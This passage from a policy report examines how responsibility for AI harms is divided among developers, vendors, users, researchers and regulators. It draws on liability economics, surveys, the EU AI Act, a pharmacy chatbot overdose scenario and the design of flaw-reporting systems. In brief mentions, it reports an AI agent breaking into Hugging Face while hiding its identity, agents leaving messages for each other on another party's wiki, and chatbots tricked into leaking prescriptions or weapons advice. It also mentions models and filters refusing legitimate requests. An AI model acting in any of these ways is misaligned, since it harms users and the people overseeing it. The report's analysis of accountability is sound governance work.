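The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed comparing the parties directly to find the "cheapest cost avoider", the one that can prevent a harm at least cost. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that if efficiency were all that mattered, the law should put the costs of accidents on this party. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so the cheapest precaution is not always the best one.

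Suppose a flaw in an AI product has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, for an expected harm of $200,000. The developer can cut the risk to 0.5% by fixing the model for $50,000. The vendor can halve whatever risk remains by adding a filter for $30,000. Users can cut the risk to 0.8% by checking the product's output, at a total cost of $150,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
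|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fix | $50,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer fix and vendor filter | $80,000 | 0.25% | $25,000 | $105,000 |
| Vendor filter | $30,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| User checks | $150,000 | 0.8% | $80,000 | $230,000 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, even though the vendor's filter costs less. User checks are worse than doing nothing, because they cost $150,000 and prevent only $120,000 of expected harm. If the developer has already made its fix, the filter isn't worth adding either, because it costs $30,000 and prevents only another $25,000 of expected harm.

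The developer still needs a reason to fix the flaw, because if all the harm falls on other people, it saves $50,000 by leaving the flaw alone. Either of the two main liability rules would give it one. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm, so it spends $50,000 to avoid $150,000 in expected payments. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand defined this as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, and skipping the fix easily meets that definition. The rules differ over who bears the $50,000 of expected harm that remains after the fix. As Schäfer and Schönenberger explain, a careful injurer bears it under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

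### What could reverse the ranking

The developer's fix alone is only $5,000 better than combining it with the filter, so fairly small changes would reverse the result. Using both would be best if the filter cost less than $25,000, or if the fix left a risk of more than 0.6% instead of 0.5%.

The best choice of precautions also depends on the size of the harm. With the other figures unchanged, no precaution is worth its cost if the harm is below $3 million. The filter alone is the best choice between $3 million and $4 million, the developer's fix alone between $4 million and $12 million, and both together above $12 million. User checks that removed 60% of the remaining risk would be worth adding once the harm exceeded $100 million. Assigning responsibility to the single cheapest avoider is therefore reasonable for ordinary product faults, but for catastrophes several parties should probably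 act at once.

The example has only one vendor. If ten vendors sold products built on the same model, each with the same risk, the developer would still pay for its fix only once. The total would be $550,000, compared with $1.3 million for ten separate filters. But the developer's fix also applies to customers who never had the problem. If it made the model refuse legitimate requests, and customers lost more than $30,000 worth of useful work as a result, the filter alone would be better. Users sometimes know things that nobody else does, such as a patient's allergies. Their checks alone would be better than the developer's fix if the checks cost less than $20,000.

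The example also assumes that each party knows what the others have done. A vendor that can't tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw has to guess. An unnecessary filter wastes $5,000, while omitting a needed one adds $70,000 to the total cost, so the vendor should install one unless it is at least 93% sure the developer has fixed the flaw. If a hub told vendors which fixes were in place, they wouldn't have to guess.

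The calculation also leaves out bankruptcy. A developer with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, so the fix reduces its own expected loss by only $15,000, and it would rather take the risk than spend $50,000. In this example, liability gives developers a financial reason to make the fix only if they have at least about $3.3 million to lose.

Often nobody will know who can prevent a harm most cheaply, especially when the kind of flaw is new. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. In AI this may often be the vendor, which has a contract with the developer and can demand a fix. Thousands of users who each expect to lose a few dollars would find it hard to organise.

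Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one reason for choosing one rule over another. The distribution of wealth is a separate reason, and they leave room for other considerations of justice. The total loss in the example would be $10 million whether it fell on one bank or on the savings of a thousand pensioners. Harms such as a wrongful arrest don't have an obvious price.

### What experts and the public think

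Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about who should deal with AI's risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, from scams to AI-designed weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

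For each risk, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of party from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did on most. Affected people mostly got 2 or 3, and users no more than 3. The order was almost reversed when the experts rated how vulnerable each party was, with users and affected people at 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the responsibility of companies that supply computing power and data as comparatively low in one place and moderate to high in another.

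The study counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself. Experts mostly reached consensus on who was most or least responsible, and disagreed more about who was moderately responsible. In written comments, some rejected the majority view outright. One expert argued that making knife manufacturers more responsible than attackers for stabbings would lead to blunt knives. Another thought that security flaws were mainly the deployer's responsibility, because no system can be expected to secure itself. ("Deployers" in the study include vendors and organisations that use AI internally.) Several pointed out that cloud companies are not neutral, since they decide which models and safety tools to offer and at what price.

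Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one score, so the ratings combine things that the four senses keep separate. A 5 for developers could mean that they ought to act, that they are able to, or that they cause the problem. The researchers did not ask what any precaution would cost or whether it would work, so the results can't be used to identify the cheapest cost avoider. The study also had no category for independent evaluators or auditors, who are among the main parties in a multi-stakeholder network.

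Members of the public gave a broadly similar answer. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 American adults in August 2025 who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Respondents answered in their own words and could name several parties. Regulators and government came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7% and users in 11.6%, while 29.5% of respondents wanted a joint effort. Few mentioned researchers or auditors.

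The gap between government and companies amounts to about 20 people, too few to conclude that Americans consider government more responsible. The 11.6% is also not comparable to a Delphi rating, because someone who didn't think to mention users might still have rated them "moderately responsible" if asked. The respondents came from an online survey platform, and 93% had used generative AI, so they were more experienced with it than the population as a whole. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier online survey in which Americans assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, so the wording of such questions evidently matters.

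Expert and public opinion can inform how responsibility is divided, but neither group can settle by vote who ought to be responsible. Experts know which controls exist and who operates them, and their comments on this are probably the most useful part of the Delphi study. Public opinion shows whom people will hold to account when something goes wrong, and a hub that ignored it would struggle to win trust. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data won't resolve it. Their panel was also skewed, with 45% working at universities, 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% coming from Europe or North America. Li and colleagues' participants often knew that chatbots make things up but rarely mentioned how companies collect training data, and people are unlikely to hold anyone responsible for a problem they have never heard of.

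### Shared duties and named owners

The joint effort that 29.5% wanted is the basic idea of a multi-stakeholder network. A serious objection is that if everyone is responsible for safety, each party can assume that another will act. Saeri and colleagues call the result an "accountability sink", in which no one is effectively responsible. They also worry that developers and governments, the two parties with the highest ratings, could fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners and to press governments for weaker rules.

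Shared responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite well-documented engineering failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Porter and colleagues see the same danger for doctors who follow a wrong recommendation from an AI tool, because the doctor is often the easiest party to sue.

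User checks in the worked example could easily become a crumple zone. If the rules make users responsible for catching the flaw, most won't check properly, because checking costs them more than it saves. When the harm occurs, the developer can truthfully say that the users failed in their duty.

The standard reply to both objections is to give each duty one named owner. Preventing a single harm may still take five duties with five owners at three organisations, and an investigator can then check which of the five failed. An employee can own a duty while the employer carries the liability. Thompson proposes a version of this for large organisations, which after a failure should give specific people the job of watching for defects in the organisation's structure and correcting them or recommending changes. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but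 these people would have precisely defined responsibilities.

The duty given to a named owner must also be reasonable, because naming an owner doesn't by itself prevent crumple zones. The safety driver was a named owner too. Porter and colleagues would ask whether the duty is clear, suits the situation, is achievable with the support available and does not conflict with the owner's other duties. A driver's duty to take control of a car instantly is not achievable. An engineer who has to release a model on Friday and also decide whether it is safe to release has conflicting duties.

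Thompson adds that overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, and notes that these qualities conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends there, which makes them less independent. A hub would face this trade-off whenever it decided whether a developer's employee or an outsider should confirm that a flaw was fixed.

Assigning duties to named owners works best for anticipated problems. If one company's agents start leaving messages for each other on someone else's wiki, existing duties may not cover the problem, leaving it without an owner. Someone must be responsible for quickly assigning an owner in such cases. The hub's staff are the natural candidates because they may be the only people who hear from both the company and the wiki's operator.

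## What users, developers, vendors, researchers and the state would each do

A hub can get its members to agree in advance on who does what in an incident, using a table that gives every task one owner. When a pharmacy's chatbot has just recommended an overdose, for example, the companies behind it have no time to negotiate their roles.

### A table of duties

The division below mostly follows what each party controls. The owner of a task can get help or pay someone else to do it, but is accountable for whether it gets done. The other parties assist the owner or receive information from it.

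| Task | User | Developer | Vendor | Third party | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Informed | Owner | Assists by testing its own product | Assists by checking the results | Informed |
| Disclose limits | Informed | Owner | Assists by explaining them to users | Assists by checking claims | Informed |
| Configure safely | Assists by following conditions of use | Assists with instructions | Owner | Informed | Informed |
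| Watch use | Assists by noticing errors | Assists by comparing vendors | Owner | Informed | Informed |
| Report | Assists by telling the vendor | Assists by warning other vendors | Owner | Assists with flaws it has found | Informed |
| Investigate | Assists with evidence | Assists by testing the model | Owner | Assists by reviewing the findings | Informed |
| Repair | Informed | Owner | Assists by installing and checking the fix | Assists by retesting | Informed |
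| Compensate | Informed | Assists by paying its share | Owner | Assists with expert evidence | Assists through the courts |
| Enforce | Assists with complaints | Informed | Informed | Assists with evidence | Owner |

"Repair" here means changing the model. Switching a filter back on is configuration, which is the vendor's job. The vendor is also responsible for the investigation, because it holds the logs of what its product did. The drawback is that the vendor may be investigating itself, so for the worst incidents the hub should probably appoint an outsider to lead.

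Some systems have no separate vendor. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was not part of any product, so OpenAI would have been responsible for the vendor's tasks as well as its own. Together, these are all the tasks in the table except enforcement.

### Users and affected people

Users can report what happened after a conversation ended. A pharmacy can see in its logs that its chatbot recommended the wrong dose, but only the customer, or a doctor treating them, can tell the pharmacy that somebody took it. Users can also save the conversation and follow the conditions of use, for instance by not asking a chatbot meant for adults about a baby's medicine.

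Users should not have to check an AI system's answers. A customer who asks about a dose, for example, does so because she doesn't know it. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a discussion that AI Singapore, a national research programme, held with companies, officials and academics. One concern was that users feel so far removed from the controls of an AI system that they trust it too much and feel less responsible for what they do with it. An organisation that uses AI, such as a hospital with its own pharmacists, can reasonably do more checking than a customer at home.

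Users need an address at the hub where they can report a problem without knowing whose model is behind the product, and they need a reply. People without an account need the same route. If the customer was asking on behalf of her father, for example, he is the one who took the pills, and he may never have seen the chatbot.

### Developers

A developer knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and which of its faults appeared in earlier versions. It also hears from many vendors, so it can notice when three pharmacies report the same wrong dose, which suggests a fault in the model rather than a pharmacy's own mistake. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can fix the fault for every vendor at once.

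The Singapore participants tried several comparisons to work out how much to expect of developers. If a model is like a raw material, its maker is responsible for its general quality but not for what others build with it. If it is more like a component, with design choices that strongly affect the finished product, the maker should be liable for more, especially when only the maker knows about its flaws. Participants also compared developers to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. The component comparison fits hosted models best, because developers can quickly change these models after release and so have more control over them than a university has over its graduates.

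Asking developers to anticipate every use would be unreasonable. The maker of a general model can test whether it gives common doses correctly, but not how one pharmacy's customers will phrase their questions or misread the answers. Reading every conversation to find out would harm privacy, and the Singapore group left open whether developers should have a continuing duty to monitor use at all. Developers do need reports from the hub with enough detail to reproduce a fault, preferably with duplicate complaints combined.

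### Vendors

A developer that sees an incorrect number in a log may not be able to tell whether it came from a student's homework or a patient's question, but a vendor such as a pharmacy knows immediately that the error is an emergency. Vendors also decide which questions their product answers, which filters are on and when a human takes over.

Vendors sit between developers and customers, so they have to pass complaints to the developer, and warnings and fixes to customers in words they understand. To do this, vendors need the hub to tell them about known flaws and which fixes are in place.

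A vendor should not have to explain why a model produced a wrong figure or accept whatever contract a developer offers. According to Norhashim, banks are directly liable when their AI systems fail, so they negotiate specific terms with developers. A small pharmacy with only a few developers to choose from has much less bargaining power, and its contract may provide the model "as is".

In the table, the vendor compensates an injured customer first because the customer knows who the vendor is. The law often leaves liability with the last company in the chain anyway, as the British government acknowledged in 2024. According to Data Protection Report's *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024), the government recognised that the companies best able to reduce the risk may then have too little reason to do so. The vendor therefore needs a way to recover the developer's share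 of the compensation.

Another option is a shared fund, which could pay the customer while the companies argue over who was at fault. *AI Regulation Proposals*, from the UKRI TAS Hub, a British research programme on autonomous systems, argues that organisations must settle responsibility for an AI system before they adopt it, and favours pooling the risk. However, careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless contributions rose after each claim.

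### Researchers and other third parties

Outside researchers can compare models from rival developers and check claims in which a company has a stake. If a developer announces that its model gives the correct medicine dose 99.9% of the time, a researcher can ask how many questions the developer tested, about which drugs and in which languages.

Researchers have no task in the table because they control no system and can't order anyone to fix one. A hub should not use them as free quality control. It also should not treat their silence as proof of safety, because a researcher who has tried 200 questions about painkillers has learned very little about how a system answers questions about insulin. Researchers need access to the systems, a contact at each company who has to reply, and legal protection.

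The table at the end of Norhashim's report gives academics only one job, taking part in controlled trials at the research stage. This seems too little. METR and Redwood Research did their most useful work on the Hugging Face incident after the damage had occurred, and under the Singapore division of responsibility no outsider would have had that role.

### The state

The state has information that nobody in the supply chain has, such as hospital admissions, police reports and intelligence. Only the state has the legal power to ban a product, fine a company or compel it to hand over its logs. It can also protect people against retaliation for reporting problems.

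Governments are poorly placed to repair models or approve every change to a product. Some Singapore participants doubted that regulators had enough experience with AI and expected confusion if the rules kept changing. A hub can tell officials early when similar reports come in from several companies and explain what those reports mean. The hub also depends on the state's powers, because a developer that ignores its duties in a voluntary table risks little more than its reputation.

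### Supply-chain duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal division of these tasks. Its main supply-chain rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and some that are part of regulated products. In the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

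Article 26 of the AI Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to follow a system's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and alert the authorities and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider first and then the authorities. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it.

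A vendor that starts as a deployer becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it still has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

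The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and a vendor that ignored it would have to do without the documentation.

The exception does not cover a company that supplies only a model or another component. That company and the provider must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. A pharmacy that builds its own chatbot on a developer's model therefore has a stronger claim to assistance than one that repurposes a finished chatbot.

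Whether the pharmacy's chatbot is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Software that advises patients on doses may count as a medical device, while a chatbot that only gives opening hours would not. If the dosing chatbot is high-risk, the pharmacy is both its provider, because it built the system, and its deployer, because it uses it to serve customers. As deployer, the pharmacy would have to report incidents to the provider, which is itself, before telling the authorities. This classification could change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

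The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, including medical devices. Even then, a product already lawfully on the market does not have to meet these duties until its design changes significantly. For now, the pharmacy has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. The developer of a general-purpose model already has duties too. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, these include giving companies that build on the model enough information about its capabilities and limitations.

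Some of the boundaries are also unclear. In June, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on supply-chain duties and substantial modification, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted.

The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If a pharmacy built a system on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the pharmacy while the AI Office supervised the model, so each would see only part of the case.

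### Other published divisions

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has published two reports on dividing these duties, with contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) assigned duties to companies by their place in the industrial chain. Those that develop AI would build safety into the design, and those that apply it would assess the risks in their own setting.

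A year later, the contributors used a better criterion in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which divides duties by each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. The difference matters in a case like July's, where OpenAI clearly controlled the prototype although the harm did not follow any supply chain. Developers would keep records of tests and updates, and companies that apply AI would report problems back to them. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest. The report's list of priority actions is similar to the table above but does not cover who should compensate victims.

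The 2026 report also assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for dividing responsibility among developers, providers, deployers and others. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries, which were better prepared overall, so the worldwide share is probably lower.

Norhashim's table divides tasks by stage, from invention to use, and often gives the same task to several parties. Developers, deployers and regulators are all supposed to establish protocols for service disruptions, and developers and deployers are both supposed to identify gaps in responsibility between them. If a chatbot fails and there is no protocol, each party can say it thought another was writing one. Google's charitable arm paid for the roundtable, though the results don't obviously favour developers.

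The newest and shortest division of responsibility is in the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a September meeting with AI companies in Scotland. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the ten principles are voluntary, and participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped write them. The National quotes one line: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms."

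Large developers' acceptance of any share is useful, but "proportionate" could refer to control, fault or profit. If an injured customer lost $1 million, the developer could blame the filter that the pharmacy switched off, the pharmacy could blame the wrong figure in the training data, and each could offer 10% as its proportionate share. The customer would be $800,000 short. "Foreseeable" also lets a company argue that nobody could have expected its agents to leave messages on a stranger's wiki.

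The principles were not meant to be a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to expect a formula for dividing responsibility. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers still have to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and be ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

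### The pharmacy chatbot, from day one to after the repair

Suppose the pharmacy in the overdose example is a chain whose chatbot runs on a model the developer hosts. The developer also supplied the filter that the pharmacy switched off. A doctor calls to report the overdose.

| Party | Day one | Week one | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and doctor | Tell the pharmacy and save the conversation | Describe what happened | Claim compensation |
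| Pharmacy | Stop dose advice, call other customers, save the logs and report | Find out why the filter was off | Test the fix, restore the service and pay the customer |
| Developer | Reproduce the error and block it for every vendor | Trace the wrong figure and prepare a fix | Update the list of known limits |
| Researcher | Stand by | Check both companies' findings | Look for similar errors with other medicines |
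| State | Decide whether to warn the public | Order action from any pharmacy that has not responded | Decide on penalties |
| Hub | Warn other vendors that use the model | Appoint the researcher and combine reports | Publish the lessons |

The pharmacy has to act before anyone knows the cause. It can leave the chatbot running for questions about opening hours, but it has to stop the dose advice. Suppose the logs show that 300 customers have asked about the medicine since the filter stopped running and 18 got the wrong dose. Staff should call all 18 that day, starting with the most recent, who may not have taken the pills yet.

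The hub should also send its warning on Monday, because other pharmacies may be using the same model without the filter. A mistaken warning would leave some of them without a feature for a few days, but more people may take an overdose if the hub waits a week for proof.

In week one, the pharmacy leads the investigation. It has an obvious reason to blame the model, and the developer has as good a reason to blame the missing filter, so the researcher runs the same questions with the filter on and off. Suppose the wrong dose appears only when the filter is off. The pharmacy then seems to be at fault, but its staff explain that they switched the filter off because it blocked legitimate questions about children's doses, and that they had complained to the developer twice. The developer now has to account for how it handled the complaints as well as for the training data.

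The developer's fix then needs testing, and a few correct answers are not enough to show that it worked. Before the fix, 6% of the answers were wrong. If the pharmacy asks the question 50 times, even an unfixed model has about a 5% chance of getting every answer right (0.94 to the power of 50). If it asks 100 times, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Rarer errors are much harder to rule out. If the repair only reduced the error rate to 0.1%, the model would have about a 90% chance of passing the 100-question test. At that rate, a chain that answers 10,000 such questions a month would still give about ten wrong doses a month. The pharmacy therefore has to keep monitoring the model's answers after the repair and keep a working filter on.

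### Open-weight models

The developer could block the error for everyone because it hosted the model. If the pharmacy had used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, the developer could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies already in use. The developer might also have gone out of business or stopped maintaining the model, leaving nobody responsible for fixing it.

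The most practical rule is that a vendor takes over the developer's tasks if it chooses a model with no continuing supplier. Most pharmacies couldn't retrain a model, but they can add a filter, switch to another model or withdraw the product. These tasks add to the cost of using a free model, and a vendor should know that before downloading one. Vendors that use the same model could also pay for one shared fix through the hub.

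A company that modifies the model may also acquire duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under European Commission guidelines, a modification that uses a third of the original computing power can create a "new" model with a new provider. According to CMS, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification. A pharmacy that trains a model further on its own leaflets would fall far below the threshold. If authorities count each modification separately, four companies could each use 30% of the original computing power, and together more than the original developer did, without any of them becoming the new provider.

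EU law requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight model may need an agreement with companies it has never heard of.

The same amendments adjust duties to what a developer can still control. The European Union's new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source.

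A hub can keep a register of the vendors that use each open model, so that it can warn them about flaws. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends keeping records of downstream use and redistribution. But people can download a model without telling anyone, and the vendors who don't register may well be those who most need the warning.

### Agents that act across several companies

Agents create the opposite problem, because one task can have too many owners. Suppose a patient's AI assistant orders medicine from a pharmacy's agent, which books a courier through a delivery company's agent. The assistant asks for a daily dose of "5", meaning 5 millilitres of syrup. The pharmacy's agent reads this as five tablets, and the courier delivers them. Each company's log looks normal, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the assistant's log with the pharmacy's.

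Three vendors now have the duty to configure safely. A reasonable default is that the company whose agent turns a message into a consequential action must check the message first. In this case that company is the pharmacy, whose agent could have refused an order that didn't specify a unit. Because this again puts a burden near the end of the chain, the default should cover only the check. The maker of the assistant that sent the ambiguous order may still owe part of the compensation.

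The pharmacy can't lead this investigation alone because it may have no contract with the assistant's maker and no right to see its logs. The hub would have to appoint someone all three companies have agreed in advance to admit. If one of them refuses or is not a member, only the state can compel it to cooperate.

The World Internet Conference recommends keeping records of each agent's identity, its messages and every handover of a task. It also recommends conditions under which an agent must stop, a way to undo its actions, and human confirmation for high-impact steps. A pharmacist who had to approve the order would probably have noticed the missing unit. Only about a third of the 24 countries in the conference's assessment had relatively stable arrangements for agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability.

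Identity records work when agents follow the rules, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. When an agent hides or loses its identity, the victim can only describe what it saw. Every developer that might have been running the agent then has to search its own logs, and the hub needs to know which developers have done so.

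## Collecting and passing on reports of flaws and incidents

The pharmacy learned of its chatbot's mistake from a doctor's phone call. Someone had to write down what the doctor said, work out whether the fault lay in one conversation or in the whole model, and decide who else needed to know that day. A hub that gets such calls all the time needs a standard procedure. The usual steps are intake, classification, triage, notifying those affected, investigation, repair and publication. Each step involves at least one choice that is hard to reverse once reports are coming in.

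### Intake

A hub has to decide whose reports it will accept. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They favour accepting reports from many kinds of people when no single group has complete information. In one study they cite, on aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff had filed 7% of the reports in the government's database and added information to another 7% filed by others.

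The hub can open a separate channel for each group or run one channel with several forms. The International Atomic Energy Agency has three systems for different kinds of nuclear facility, while MedWatch, the American system for reporting problems with medicines, has different forms for different groups within a single system. A single channel seems better for AI, because a customer who gets a wrong dose has no way of knowing which company's channel to use.

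Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. The systems differed in which flaws they accepted and how they labelled them. The forms often left out details that recipients needed, and recipients rarely passed reports on. Few systems told people what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

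People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted thorough ones. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields and covered 11 kinds of information. The longest form, from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53 fields but covered only 19 kinds, so a form can get much longer without collecting much more information. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, covers 22 kinds with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all.

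Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Anonymity encourages reports from people who would otherwise stay silent, but the hub usually can't ask them follow-up questions. A hub could solve this by giving each anonymous reporter a case number and a page where staff can leave questions.

### Classification

A channel that accepts only some kinds of report saves its staff from reading ones they can't use, but reporters have to work out what it accepts. Google's programme for AI flaws, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted reports of only three. FLARE-AI accepts all reports and sorts them afterwards, which seems right for a hub, since an outsider can't tell which of the hub's members will want a report.

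The sorting starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the other two questions produce four types of report, which the pharmacy's chatbot can illustrate.

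| | Someone could use it maliciously | Malicious use is not the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has happened | Security incident: a thief tricks the chatbot into revealing customers' prescriptions | Real-world incident: a customer takes an overdose |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability: a researcher discovers the trick before any thief does | Hazard: a pharmacist spots the wrong dose before any customer asks for it |

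The reporter then sees only the questions that fit the type. Someone reporting the overdose doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

### Triage

Triage means deciding which reports to deal with first. The harm that another day of delay would do is a better guide than the worst thing that could happen. Suppose a hub receives two reports on the same morning. In one, a researcher has found a way to get weapons advice out of a model and has told nobody else. In the other, a doctor reports an overdose linked to a pharmacy chatbot that is still recommending the same dose. The weapons flaw could eventually do far more damage and needs an engineer soon, but the pharmacy report should go first because more people may take the pills today and a warning takes an hour to write.

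This ranking would change if the researcher's method were already on social media. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently want to know whether a flaw is public, yet only two of the forms, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, included that question. The center is a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle software flaws together.

Developers also need to know the exact version of the model, and how and in which country the person used it. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms asked only for the model's name. An engineer who gets a report that "Claude" gave a wrong answer may spend days trying to reproduce the error in the wrong version.

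### Sending one report to many recipients

Eight of the 12 systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors in practice, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI makes reporting one flaw to several developers much less work. The reporter fills in the form once and names the affected models. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, with standard labels for the model, the type of flaw and the harm. It uses those labels to suggest recipients, such as each model's developer, a coordinator like CERT and a public incident database. The reporter chooses among them, and the system sends the report by official email or a direct connection between computers. It can also convert the report into formats that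 some recipients already use. Reporters can instead download the file and send it themselves.

FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally. It therefore lacks the archive that would make a hub an attractive target for intruders, but its operators also can't notice when the same control keeps failing at different companies. The database operators and coordinators who receive the reports have to look for such patterns, and each gets only the reports that reporters choose to send them.

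There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They found some terms ambiguous, and some questions lacked an "unknown" option, so the form's developers changed it. These sessions did not measure whether more people would report flaws, whether recipients would sort reports faster or whether anyone would repair flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. The 49 experts also came mainly from North America and Europe, and from organisations such as universities, developers and security groups, so nobody knows how a pharmacy customer would manage with the form.

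### From notice to publication

The main choice when notifying people is how much to tell each of them. The pharmacy's customers need to know which medicine is involved and whom to call, but not the exact wording that triggers the flaw, which would mostly help someone who wanted to exploit it. FLARE-AI is similarly designed so that developers get full technical details, while incident databases get only the public part.

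Investigations again raise the conflict between learning and punishing. Wei and Heim report that systems built for both purposes are rare, and suggest that countries wanting both use separate systems. Investigators also have to decide how long to keep a faulty AI system unchanged, because a quick repair protects users but can destroy evidence. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to investigate promptly, but bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. In the pharmacy's case, staff could copy the settings and logs and then switch the filter back on within the hour.

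The hub has to choose when to close a case. It is safer to wait until every vendor that received the warning has confirmed installing the fix and an outsider has tried to reproduce the fault. If the hub closes the case when the developer announces a fix, the pharmacy may still be running the old version, and a short test can miss rare errors. Waiting delays closure and will make the hub's figures look worse.

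The last choice is who can keep a report from the public. Nine of the 12 systems had some way for reports to be published. A developer can reasonably ask for a delay until a flaw is fixed, but it might also ask in order to postpone embarrassment, and the hub's staff often won't be able to tell the difference. If the deadline for publication is fixed, they don't have to judge the developer's motive.

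### The SAFE draft

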